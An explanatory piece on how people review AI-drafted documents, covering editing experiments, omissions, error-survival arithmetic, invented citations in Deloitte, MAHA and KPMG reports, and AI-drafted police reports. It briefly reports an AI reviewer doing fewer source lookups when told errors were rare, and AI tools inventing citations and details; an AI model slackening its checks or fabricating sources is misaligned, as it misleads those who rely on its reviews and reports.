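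### Fluency as a misleading cue

Before language models, bad prose was a useful warning of other errors. A report with muddled sentences and three spellings of the same name had probably been put together in a hurry, so an experienced editor would check its figures too. AI drafts have few such flaws, whether or not their figures are right.

Hazra and colleagues measured how readability affects editing. They recruited 300 people with a background in computer science and excluded three from the analysis because their responses were malformed. Each participant received three abstracts to prepare for submission to an imaginary conference, along with excerpts from the underlying papers. Some abstracts were the published originals and others came from GPT-4o. Participants had a reason to take care, because they would earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, chosen at random.

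When participants didn't know who had written an abstract, they changed an average of about 310 characters in the human versions and about 63 fewer in the AI versions. They also rated the AI versions as more readable, and the more readable they found any abstract, the less they changed. Their trust in AI made little difference. Participants with doctorates were an exception and edited the AI abstracts more heavily, perhaps because they had read enough abstracts to be less impressed by smooth writing.

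None of this was a mistake by the participants. The researchers had already checked the excerpts for accuracy, reviewers accepted both kinds of edited abstract about equally often, and readability is a sensible guide to how much polishing a text needs. It becomes a problem when an editor also uses readability to decide how much checking the text needs, which this experiment wasn't designed to measure.

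Telling participants that AI had written an abstract did not make them edit more. The average number of changed characters fell from 245 to 210, and the share of abstracts that reviewers accepted rose from 71 to 77 per cent, but neither difference was statistically significant. An organisation shouldn't count on an "AI draft" label to make its reviewers more thorough.

### What the author knows and the reviewer doesn't

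A report's author knows a lot that isn't in the report. An analyst who counted damp flats, for example, knows that inspectors went back to 60 of them, that one inspector's handwriting was hard to read, and that the ground-floor figure was settled after a long argument, so she knows which numbers to worry about. To a reviewer who receives the finished draft, all 200 claims look equally solid.

A reviewer can ask a colleague where a figure in their draft came from, but if an AI wrote the draft, there may be nobody to ask. An agent's log can help by showing which files it opened. If the reviewer asks the model afterwards why it wrote the figure, the model generates a new answer, which may not describe how it actually produced the figure.

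A little background knowledge can matter more than careful reading. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) mentions an audit of three commercial AI scribes, programs that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. Two of the three produced notes of telephone consultations that described a physical examination. The doctor who made the call would know at once that this was impossible, but a colleague who read only the note might find nothing odd in it.

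In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), ten resident physicians at NYU Langone Health edited accounts of 100 hospital stays. For each stay, a resident read the patient's record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve each of two accounts, one by the patient's physicians and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The residents changed 31.5 per cent of the AI text and 44.8 per cent of the physicians' text.

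Senior physicians then made 200 comparisons of the edited accounts. They found the AI-based accounts more complete but slightly worse on invented or mistaken statements. The physician-based account did better on such statements in 52 comparisons and the AI-based account in 19, and they saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the differences were minor, and overall quality was about equal. Small and colleagues nevertheless call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now.

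Three minutes is very little time, so the result may reflect haste as much as AI. The software was also an early one that summarized summaries, which muddled the order of events. The hospital has since had it changed so that each fact in a draft links to the clinical note it came from, which gives the reviewer a little of what the author would have known.

### Where editing clearly helps

People are good at improving AI prose. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) paid 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and literary non-fiction written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of paragraphs they had not seen before: the raw AI text, another writer's edit and an automatic edit. They ranked the human edit first 65 per cent of the time and the raw text last 60 per cent of the time.

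The writers mostly fixed awkward wording, poor sentence structure, needless explanation and clichés. They didn't fully agree on where the problems were. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 changes per paragraph and the other two made about six. The models are two years old, and newer ones may leave less to fix. More importantly for reports, the experiment covers only style, because a short story has no sources to check.

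The most encouraging result for factual documents comes from a study in Kyoto. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned hospital physicians to edit AI drafts or write from scratch. Seventeen physicians finished, each producing a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated eye patients. Specialists scored each document from 0 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

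| Document | AI draft, unedited | Physician alone | AI draft, edited by a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The edited drafts scored higher than both the unedited AI drafts and the documents physicians wrote alone. In the main analysis, however, the advantage over unaided physicians was statistically significant only for the referral letters. A single specialist scored each case, and the specialists could often guess which group a document came from. The AI was a small, fast model that filled in templates, so its drafts may have been easier to improve than a stronger model's would be.

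In Seoul, by contrast, Song and colleagues' specialists rated the unedited AI drafts above the edited versions for completeness (4.34 against 4.23 on a five-point scale) and correctness (4.45 against 4.38). Editing made the notes more concise and left their clinical usefulness unchanged. The losses were tiny, and they disappeared when Song and colleagues counted only the first time a specialist saw each case. But they suggest that an editor who tightens a good draft can also take out something correct.

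Human review was still useful in Seoul. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the passage, but the least experienced left it in. An error like this barely changes an average quality score, although it may be the one that matters most to the patient.

Review can also remove most errors when there are many. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Speech recognition tends to make obvious errors, such as a similar-sounding word that makes nonsense of the sentence, and a doctor who dictated the note remembers what it should say. Someone reviewing a fluent report on a subject they haven't researched has neither advantage.

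### What is missing from the page

Omissions are common in AI text. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of all errors. Not every omission matters. Song and colleagues found six in their 50 drafts, but the same items were also missing from the notes the six physicians had written unaided in 21 of 36 cases.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, argues that reviewing a draft cannot reveal what it leaves out, "even in principle". A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether it is real, but has to repeat the research to find a precedent the AI missed, because nothing in the brief points to it.

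This argument is convincing for a legal brief, where the missing precedent could be anywhere in the case law, but it is too strong for a summary. Someone checking an executive summary has the whole report and can go through its findings one at a time, which is much less work than writing the report again. A research report may involve both situations. A reviewer can compare the draft with any documents that analysts supplied, but if an agent chose the documents, the reviewer also has to ask what it didn't find, which means repeating at least some of the search.

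The share of omissions that human readers catch varies with how much help they have. According to Fox and colleagues, Biro's physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, about the same as for outright errors, so people may not be especially bad at spotting omissions. Clinicians in *CARE* (2026), who had the source document next to the summary, found 50.4 per cent, so having the source open seems to help a good deal. In another study, twelve radiologists caught between 42 and 92 per cent, but those omissions were single words, and a reader can often tell from the sentence itself that a word is missing.

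Automated reviewers have a clearer weakness in detecting deletions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven that every AI system missed were all deletions.

Editors also tend to cut more than they add. In Small and colleagues' study, residents removed an average of 396 characters from each AI draft and added 197. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, only 8 per cent of the writers' changes were insertions. The cutting was reasonable, since the editors in New York were asked to be concise and AI text is often wordy. But because editors add so little, an omission in the first draft has a good chance of remaining in the final version.

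### How many errors survive a review

Suppose a report contains 200 factual claims, each with a 3 per cent chance of being false, and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the false ones. These numbers are invented, and Biro's physicians caught a smaller share of errors than 60 per cent. On average, the draft would contain six false claims (200 × 0.03), and 2.4 of them (6 × 0.4) would remain in the published report.

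The chance that the report comes out clean is smaller than most people would guess. Each claim has a 1.2 per cent chance of being false and getting through, so the chance that none does is (1 − 0.012)²⁰⁰, or about 9 per cent. (If exactly six claims are false, the reviewer has to catch all six, and the chance is 0.6⁶, about 5 per cent.)

| Review | False claims left, on average | Chance that none is left |
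|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.2% |
| One reviewer who catches a third | 4 | 2% |
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 2.4 | 9% |
| Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% | 1 | 38% |
| One reviewer who catches 90% | 0.6 | 55% |

The row for two reviewers is probably too optimistic because it is calculated as if they miss errors independently. An error that seems plausible to one reviewer tends to seem plausible to the other. The second reviewer may also check less carefully if they know someone has already checked the draft.

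Editors may also catch a smaller share of errors as drafts get better. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for a target object missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent of the time when one in a hundred did. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes something similar in an AI reviewer. The model checked 40 drafts, 30 per cent of them faulty, and could look up figures in companies' accounts. When the experimenters told it that 3 per cent were faulty, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. If human editors behave like this, halving the number of errors in a draft will not halve the number in the published report.

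Spot checks take less work than checking every claim, but they can easily miss false ones. If six of the 200 claims are false and someone checks 20 at random, the chance of picking at least one false claim is 1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196 × 175/195), or about 47 per cent. The product in brackets is the chance that all six are among the 180 unchecked claims. If the checker recognises only 60 per cent of the false claims they check, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 31 per cent. The checker would need to sample 78 claims to have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false claim.

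A sample with no errors is therefore only weak evidence that the report is accurate. Even if 26 of the 200 claims were false, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. Finding an error is more informative, because one false claim in 20 suggests about ten in the whole report, though that estimate is very uncertain. Correcting only that claim and publishing would be the wrong response.

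This calculation gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong house number counts as much as a wrong headline figure. It also covers only the claims that are in the report, so it leaves out the missing roof survey.

### Ways of checking and what they cost

The simplest advice is to open the sources. The best measurement of how much this helps comes from *Counting the Bandages*, which tested an AI reviewer. The reviewer caught none of the defective drafts when it could not look anything up, 32 per cent with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. There were only 25 defective drafts at each setting, and a person might have spotted some by experience. But to a person as well as an AI, a wrong figure that fits its sentence looks like any other figure until someone compares it with the accounts.

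A reviewer who opens a source also has to read the relevant part. Clicking on a link and finding a real article is enough to catch an invented reference but not a misreported one.

Checking a draft claim by claim is a thorough way to find errors, but it can't find omissions, because the reviewer's list of claims comes from the draft. Fox and colleagues tested the reverse procedure, working from source to draft, on AI reviewers of clinical notes. When the models were simply asked for problems, including missing facts, they did little better than chance on omissions, and rewording the question didn't help much. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the better of two versions flagged only 37 per cent of the notes with an omission, along with 6 per cent of the sound ones. The study's lead author works for a company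 that runs such checks commercially, though the result is unfavourable to AI reviewers.

Human reviewers can work in the same direction. The housing department's reviewer could list the main findings in the inspection records before opening the draft, then tick off each one that appears in it. Nobody in these experiments tried this with human reviewers, but the list gives a reviewer specific items to look for, unlike an instruction to "check that nothing is missing".

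Software can also suggest what a summary may be missing. In *CARE*, three clinicians reviewed AI summaries with or without markers on source sentences that the summary might have left out. All three covered more of the true omissions with the markers, but this score counts an omission that the software marked even if the clinician ignored it. All three also highlighted more true omissions themselves, which is more persuasive. They endorsed only about half of the markers, so they weren't just agreeing with the software. With only three clinicians, these results are promising but tentative.

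To reduce anchoring, reviewers can commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people stop and think before accepting an AI's advice. Participants followed wrong advice less often, but they liked these designs less. The tasks were short decisions about meals, which are very different from reviewing a 40-page report. For a report, the equivalent would be an analyst counting the damp flats again before looking at the draft's figure, a step that a busy department might understandably skip.

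Careful review can use up the time that AI saved. Physicians in Song and colleagues' study cut the median time for a note from 69.5 to 32 seconds, but other results are less favourable. In Kyoto, editing an AI draft took about a minute less than writing a discharge summary and almost a minute more than writing a referral letter, though neither difference was statistically significant. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. Dartmouth researchers who analysed 146,000 online conversations between patients and physicians report that editing an AI reply may take longer than writing one (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

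Reports are longer and their sources are more scattered. At a guessed four minutes per claim, checking all 200 against their sources would take over 13 hours, while checking a random sample of 20 would take 80 minutes. Most organisations will want something in between, and it makes sense to check every claim that a recommendation depends on and sample the rest. For the housing department, that means starting with the number of damp flats and the comparison between flats with and without fans. Somebody also has to find out whether the flats without fans are the oldest, which could take five minutes or a week, depending on whether the department recorded when each block was built.

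## Why have signed reports carried invented sources?

A reviewer needs only a minute or two to check whether a cited book exists. Yet since May 2025, a US government commission, Deloitte and KPMG have all published reports that cite nonexistent works or garble references to real ones. Each report carried the name of a firm or of people whose reputations could suffer from such errors.

### Deloitte's footnotes

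The Deloitte case is the best documented, because two Australian departments released much of the correspondence under freedom-of-information law. In December 2024 the employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and official policy. It charged A$440,000 and delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

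Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The client had agreed to one use, a ChatGPT-based tool that helped analyse the code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used AI for two "publishing related tasks". They had it shorten a summary of a court case, and they gave it their source list and draft citations with a prompt to complete the citations according to a style guide.

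Someone may have used AI to find sources as well as to format them, though the released letters don't establish that. If the source list was complete, formatting it would not have required adding a book that wasn't on it. Two footnotes also end in fragments of government web addresses joined by "+2" or "+10", which look like text copied from a ChatGPT web search.

Deloitte had trained its staff to compare AI output with the source material. According to the September letter, they reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later Joanne Gorton, chief executive of Deloitte in Australia, apologised to the client because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two statements can both be true, since staff could have reviewed the output hastily without following the proper process, but it is unclear from either who checked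 the output or which sources they opened.

The client also looked at the footnotes. Three days before the deadline, an official emailed Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", including broken links in footnote 47 and ten others, according to files released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). In the final report, footnote 48 attributes a book about the welfare agency Centrelink to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who never wrote it. The citation has no link, so a check for broken links would not have caught the error.

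Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the same university, noticed the book because he knew Crawford's work. It was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret", he said in Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the press. In *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, Shmatko, Esau and Cui later counted 19 hallucinations among the report's 141 citations. They work for GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking references.

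The *Australian Financial Review* sent its questions on 22 August. That afternoon Deloitte drafted a statement standing by its findings and explaining that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". By evening it had sent the client a list of replacements. A nonexistent book attributed to Crawford appeared in six footnotes, each with its own page numbers. Deloitte replaced all six citations with one chapter Crawford had co-written, and gave no page numbers.

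Deloitte also assured the client that the errors affected only the footnotes and the reference list. Five days later the newspaper asked about a quotation in the main text, from a judge in a leading case on automated welfare debts. Deloitte had cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's order, which has no such paragraphs.

The employment department learned about the AI work on the citations from Deloitte's letter to the finance department. In a second set of files from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, complained that Deloitte had never told her department that AI caused the errors. She noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and demanded the final instalment of A$97,587. Deloitte repaid it, which came to about 22 per cent of the fee. (iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of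 Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* puts the refund at $290,000, but that is the whole fee in US dollars.)

The department published a corrected version on 3 October. Deloitte's list of changes includes a new disclosure of AI use, but the disclosure covers only the code analysis, for which the client had approved AI. It doesn't mention the AI use that went wrong, which was on the citations and the court case. Karp, a correspondent for the *Australian Financial Review*, reported new citation errors in the corrected version. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page now carries another correction, dated 3 February 2026. By December 2025 the partner responsible was leaving the firm, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), and the head of the employment department believed that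 Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a commission of US cabinet officials and government scientists published a report President Trump had ordered on chronic illness in children. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, led the commission and promoted the report as "gold-standard" science.

A week later two reporters published NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*. They had looked up the references and written to the scientists named in them. Seven of the sources didn't appear to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, told them that she had done research on adolescent mental health but had not written the paper credited to her. (Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, counts four nonexistent papers and puts the other three down to misrepresented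 findings.)

The reporters also found that the commission had misread real studies. It cited one review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review had not covered therapy. It also cited a study of college students as evidence about children's sleep.

The *Washington Post* went through all 522 footnotes in the White House MAHA report. Its analysis also ran in the Daily Herald as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. At least 37 footnotes appeared more than once, and at least 21 links were dead. Some web addresses contained "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT sometimes leaves in its output.

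The markers are strong evidence that someone copied references from ChatGPT. They are weaker evidence that AI invented the missing studies, because at least one marker was attached to a real newspaper article about baby formula. AI very likely did invent them, but the administration has not confirmed it. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, referred a question about AI to the health department, which didn't answer PolitiFact's enquiry. Nobody has said publicly who was supposed to check the references.

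Leavitt blamed "formatting issues" and said they did "not negate the substance of the report". Officials removed one "oaicite" marker from the online version that afternoon and had begun replacing references by the evening. The report did have formatting problems, such as wrong issue numbers and broken links, but these do not explain why it cited research that nobody had carried out.

### KPMG's case studies

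KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025 to present its annual study of customer experience. The report had no outside client. All 45 of its citations are in one chapter, which describes how companies in various countries use AI agents.

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* assesses each of KPMG's citations. Five were accurate, 28 led to a recognisable source but had a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to trace. Most of the references were therefore distorted versions of real ones.

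The investigators then compared the claims with the 33 sources they could identify. Of these, 12 supported the claim they were cited for, 7 partly supported it and 14 didn't support it. KPMG cited an article about the telecoms company KPN as evidence of AI agents, but the "agents" in the article are people. It also cited a 2019 press release as evidence of a Japanese railway's AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI.

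The bank UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all said that a KPMG report on agentic AI made untrue or misleading claims about them, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. KPMG withdrew the report in 2026. It said it expected its staff to follow its AI guidelines, including "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources".

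KPMG didn't say in its statement whether anyone used AI to write the report. GPTZero infers that someone did from the pattern of errors and its own detection software, and only suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the sources. GPTZero also profits from worry about false citations. But anyone can repeat its comparison of claims with sources, and the four organisations could judge claims about their own activities without GPTZero's software.

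### How the references passed review

An invented reference usually looks right. Tuquero notes that the ones in the US health report were correctly formatted, listed reputable journals and had realistic identification numbers. The supposed authors often worked on the subject, as Keyes did. A reviewer who partly knows the field may find a familiar name reassuring, although Rudge knew it well enough to find the name suspicious.

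Timing probably mattered at Deloitte. The team used AI on the citations after the review was over, so any specialist who had approved an earlier draft would not have seen the footnotes the client received.

In both government cases, people also treated references as a matter of presentation. Deloitte called its work on citations a publishing task, its client listed broken links under formatting, and Leavitt later used the word "formatting" too. Treating references this way affects who handles them. The person who formats the footnotes may not have read the sources or know what each one is meant to support, while the person who made the claim assumes the footnote is still the one they wrote. This explanation is plausible but not established, since neither Deloitte nor the commission has said who was responsible for the references.

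Deloitte's report had 19 hallucinations among its 141 citations, so a random spot check of 20 would have had about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. Deloitte's reviewers did find some errors, but they may have corrected each one as if it were an isolated slip. The invented sources in the US health report were harder to catch. There were seven among 522 footnotes, so a check of 20 would have had only about a 24 per cent chance of including any, and a conscientious reviewer could easily have missed them all. The check would more likely have turned up a dead link or a wrong author, which would have given the reviewer a reason to look further.

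The Australian department knew that Deloitte was using AI and had assessed the risks of the code analysis, but it didn't know about a later use that the team apparently considered too minor to mention. Disclosing that use to the department might have helped. After fake citations turned up in another Deloitte report, for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, the Canadian government began to require bidders to disclose "all intended uses" of AI, iAfrica reports. Bidders can only disclose the uses they foresee, though, and they may not know months ahead that someone will ask a chatbot to tidy the footnotes.

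A report can also repeat a reference that was invented elsewhere. In 2026 EY Canada withdrew a report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes that cited a nonexistent study by the consultancy McKinsey. GPTZero found the same reference, word for word, in a financial technology blog published six months earlier, according to ACS Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*. Banning AI from writing references would not stop a person from copying one like this. Whoever copied it, person or program, would have had to look for the McKinsey study to discover that it didn't exist.

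### Did the conclusions survive?

Deloitte and the White House both argued that the errors did not change their conclusions. This is a reasonable defence in principle, because a false reference removes the support for a claim without making the claim false. Deloitte's main findings concerned software, and many of its footnotes refer to interviews and internal documents. If its engineers found defects in the code, those defects are real even though the report also cited an invented law book.

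But Deloitte first gave this assurance on the day the questions arrived, before it had reviewed the whole report and before anyone had asked about the judge. The project also compared the system with the law. Rudge considered the misquoted court case more serious than the invented books because it misstated the law to a government relying on the report.

Janina Boughey, who co-wrote the chapter that Deloitte substituted for Crawford's book, reviewed some of the replacement references. In an article quoted by the AI Incident Database, she said they didn't support one of Deloitte's statements and might support two others, but only in a general way. In Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, Rudge says that Deloitte sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had no particular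 source.

If a firm can replace its references without changing a conclusion, the conclusion probably never depended on them. This partly supports Deloitte's defence of its findings, but it also means the footnotes gave the client a false idea of where those findings came from.

For the US health report, Tuquero compared the wording before and after officials replaced the nonexistent sources.

| Original claim | Claim with a real source |
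|---|---|
| 20–25% of adolescents reported symptoms of anxiety and 15–20% symptoms of depression | The new source gives 21% and 17% |
| Advertising of antidepressants was linked to "inappropriate parental requests" for them | Advertising "is believed to encourage" greater use of psychiatric drugs, based on a study of data from 1994 to 2001 |
| Doctors overprescribe in an estimated 25–40% of mild asthma cases | There is "evidence of overprescription", with no figures |

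After the corrections, the first claim was almost unchanged, the second was weaker, and the third no longer included numbers. The report's broad message, that American children take too much medicine, is so vague that nearly any correction of this kind would leave it intact. But the changes would have mattered to a health official who wanted to know how many asthma prescriptions to question.

Clients may accept that errors didn't affect a report's findings and still want their money back. In 2026, AI errors came to light in a report Deloitte had written for the government of Western Australia on merging three universities. Officials agreed that the errors hadn't changed the modelling or the findings, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. But they demanded a refund of the full A$166,000 fee and suspended Deloitte from most state contracts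 for three months.

### Errors that are harder to find

These cases came to light because people can check whether a source exists without knowing much about the subject. GPTZero found the KPMG report with an automated search for hallucinated citations. No comparable search exists for reports that misstate a real study's result or count damp flats twice, so someone has to read the study or recount the flats.

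The KPMG figures suggest that checking only whether sources exist would miss unsupported claims. Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported the claim attached to it, compared with 11 of the 28 garbled ones. Five is a tiny sample, and one of those five footnotes may have been in the wrong place, but there is no sign that a correct reference meant a sound claim.

The known cases don't show how common invented sources are. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* cites a study in *The Lancet* that found fabricated references in about 57 of every 10,000 biomedical papers by early 2026, twelve times the rate in 2023. Nobody has made a similar count for government and consultancy reports, which often give shorter references that readers rarely check.

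This kind of exposure will probably become rarer as language models get better at supplying real references, whether or not the claims improve. Rudge started looking because the report cited a book that couldn't exist. If the AI had cited something Crawford really wrote, Rudge might never have checked the reference to the judge.

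## What does an officer's signature add to an AI-drafted police report?

The people who approved reports with invented sources could find the errors only by looking things up. A police officer who signs an AI-drafted report was usually at the incident and can also check the draft against memory. Police reports should therefore be a favourable case for the approved draft, in which a person signs an AI text with little or no change. Mistakes in them can do serious harm, because a police report is often the only official record of an incident and can influence whether someone stays in jail and what plea bargain a prosecutor offers (Ferguson, 2025, *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*).

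### From a recording to a narrative

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police, launched the best-known drafting tool, Draft One, in April 2024. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and speech-recognition software transcribes it. The officer enters the type of incident, its severity and whether there was an arrest. Draft One then sends the transcript and Axon's instructions to a language model, which writes a narrative in a standard order, from the background of the incident to the grounds for suspicion. The model was GPT-4 when Adams, Barter and colleagues tested the tool in *No Man's Hand* (2024). In its product leaflet, *Draft One*, Axon promises a draft within five minutes of the end of an incident.

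The leaflet also says that "creativity" is turned off. This presumably refers to the setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Turning it down makes the output more predictable, but the most likely sentence can still be false.

Draft One doesn't process the video. A shove or a smell of alcohol gets into the draft only if somebody mentions it, so the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, trained its officers to describe aloud what they were doing and seeing. Officers can now also type or dictate extra details for the software to use. A competitor, Code Four, advertises that its software uses images as well as sound.

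### What officers must do before they sign

Draft One leaves bracketed blanks for details that the transcript doesn't supply. According to an Axon web page, officers can't copy the narrative into their report until they have dealt with every blank. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that investigated Draft One in 2025, found that officers could simply delete the blanks. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes another system that requires the officer to edit every blank before continuing. In both systems, the blanks cover only the gaps that the software has detected. If a suspect was sweating and looking around but nobody said so, the officer has to remember to add it without a prompt.

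Draft One can also plant errors for officers to find and remove. In a demonstration that reporters watched in Warren, Michigan, the draft cleared the main suspect because of an alibi "involving a time loop", according to WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*.

Departments can set a minimum share of the text that the officer has to write. Warren chose 10 per cent, or 50 words of a 500-word narrative. An officer could meet that minimum by describing the weather and still leave a false accusation in the AI-drafted text.

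At the end, the officer signs a declaration. In the version used in Gilbert, Arizona, reproduced in ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, the officer states that they have reviewed the report in detail and believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". The officer is vouching that the report matches their memory, which doesn't require replaying the recording. Arizona's state police have a stricter rule. Their lawyer told Pereira and Watts (*AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*) that troopers must compare the draft with body-camera footage and other evidence before submitting it.

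These controls depend on each department's settings and on the software working properly. Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times, as EFF learned from the department's records.

### Whether anyone keeps the first draft

In 2025, Draft One didn't save its drafts, so the original was gone once an officer had copied the text into another system and closed the window. EFF quotes an Axon product manager who called this deliberate, because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the declaration, but not whether the officer had edited it.

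In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon defended not keeping the AI draft, saying that police have long kept only the final, approved report. EFF replied that an officer's discarded drafts all come from one person, whereas an AI draft and the officer's version come from two different parties. EFF has the better argument, because without the first draft, a supervisor can't tell whether an officer rewrote half the narrative or signed it unchanged, and a defence lawyer can't find out whether the officer or the AI introduced a false statement.

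There seem to be no published figures on how much officers change the AI drafts, though Axon may know more. Axon (2025) says it indefinitely keeps the "insights" from its analysis of officers' edits, after removing personal details.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists a retention report for original AI drafts, so departments can evidently now keep them. But a saved draft doesn't reveal Axon's instructions to the model. In the Just Science podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Ian Adams, the criminologist and former police officer who led the Manchester study, argued that these instructions should not be hidden from the public or the officer. Stanley's *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2026) adds a reason to examine them, since the vendor may also sell equipment that appears in the reports. Axon, for example, makes Tasers and has an interest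 in how a narrative describes their use.

### The officer's memory

An officer who was at the scene can check the draft against their own memory, which an outside reviewer can't do. If the draft says that a man shouted, the officer may remember that he whispered. The officer also knows things that no microphone picked up, and courts often need that information. In a use-of-force case, for instance, it matters what the officer saw and believed when the force was used.

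However, reading the draft may change what the officer remembers. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash, then asked one group how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other and asked another group the same question with "smashed into" instead of "hit". A week later, 14 per cent of the "hit" group and 32 per cent of the "smashed" group remembered broken glass, although the film showed none. A whole narrative could have a stronger influence than one verb. But the draft comes from a recording of the real event, so much of what it suggests will be true.

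The American Civil Liberties Union opposes these tools in a white paper (ACLU, 2024). Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports* summarises its argument that officers should record what they remember before an AI draft can contaminate their memory. An officer's account is useful to a court partly because it is separate from the recording. If the draft fills gaps in the officer's memory, the signed report and the footage will agree, but their agreement will be weaker evidence.

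Writing also helps people remember. On Just Science, Adams said friends sometimes ask him about incidents he attended as an officer that he can't recall because he never wrote a report. Another guest, the former deputy police chief Christian Quinn, worried that an officer asked in court about a report might answer that the AI wrote it and "I signed it". Nobody appears to have tested how AI drafts affect officers' memories, so this concern is based on research in other settings and on experience.

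Adams suggests that officers begin with their own notes or a dictated account, have the AI turn that into a draft, and then edit every sentence. This resembles the experiments in which people committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. It would preserve the officer's independent memory, but it would lose some of the time savings that departments buy the software for.

### A frog and a threat

An AI draft of a police report in Heber City, Utah, became widely known in January 2026 for saying that an officer had turned into a frog. The officer's body camera had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts the case from local television coverage, which traced the draft to Draft One. The department, which was testing both Draft One and Code Four, kept using AI and added more review.

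Anyone can tell this is wrong without having been there. If the officer had missed the error, a sergeant or a prosecutor would have stopped the report.

*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an error that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the footage the woman said there were no threats. An officer caught the error while testing the software on a past case. In a live case, a sergeant reading the report would have seen nothing strange in it, and a prosecutor might have taken the threat as a reason to oppose bail. Of the report's several readers, only the officer could have caught the error without going back to the recording.

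The planted errors are a poor test for this reason. The idea behind them is sensible, since people who search for something rare tend to miss it, and a few certain finds may keep officers alert. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into scans of real bags for the same purpose, but those images look like real weapons. A time loop looks like nothing in a real police report, so an officer can find it by skimming and may then feel that the checking is done.

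### Time saved and quality

Axon's launch publicity quoted an officer who said Draft One had cut report-writing time by 82 per cent. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, the figure came from Fort Collins, Colorado, officers' own estimates.

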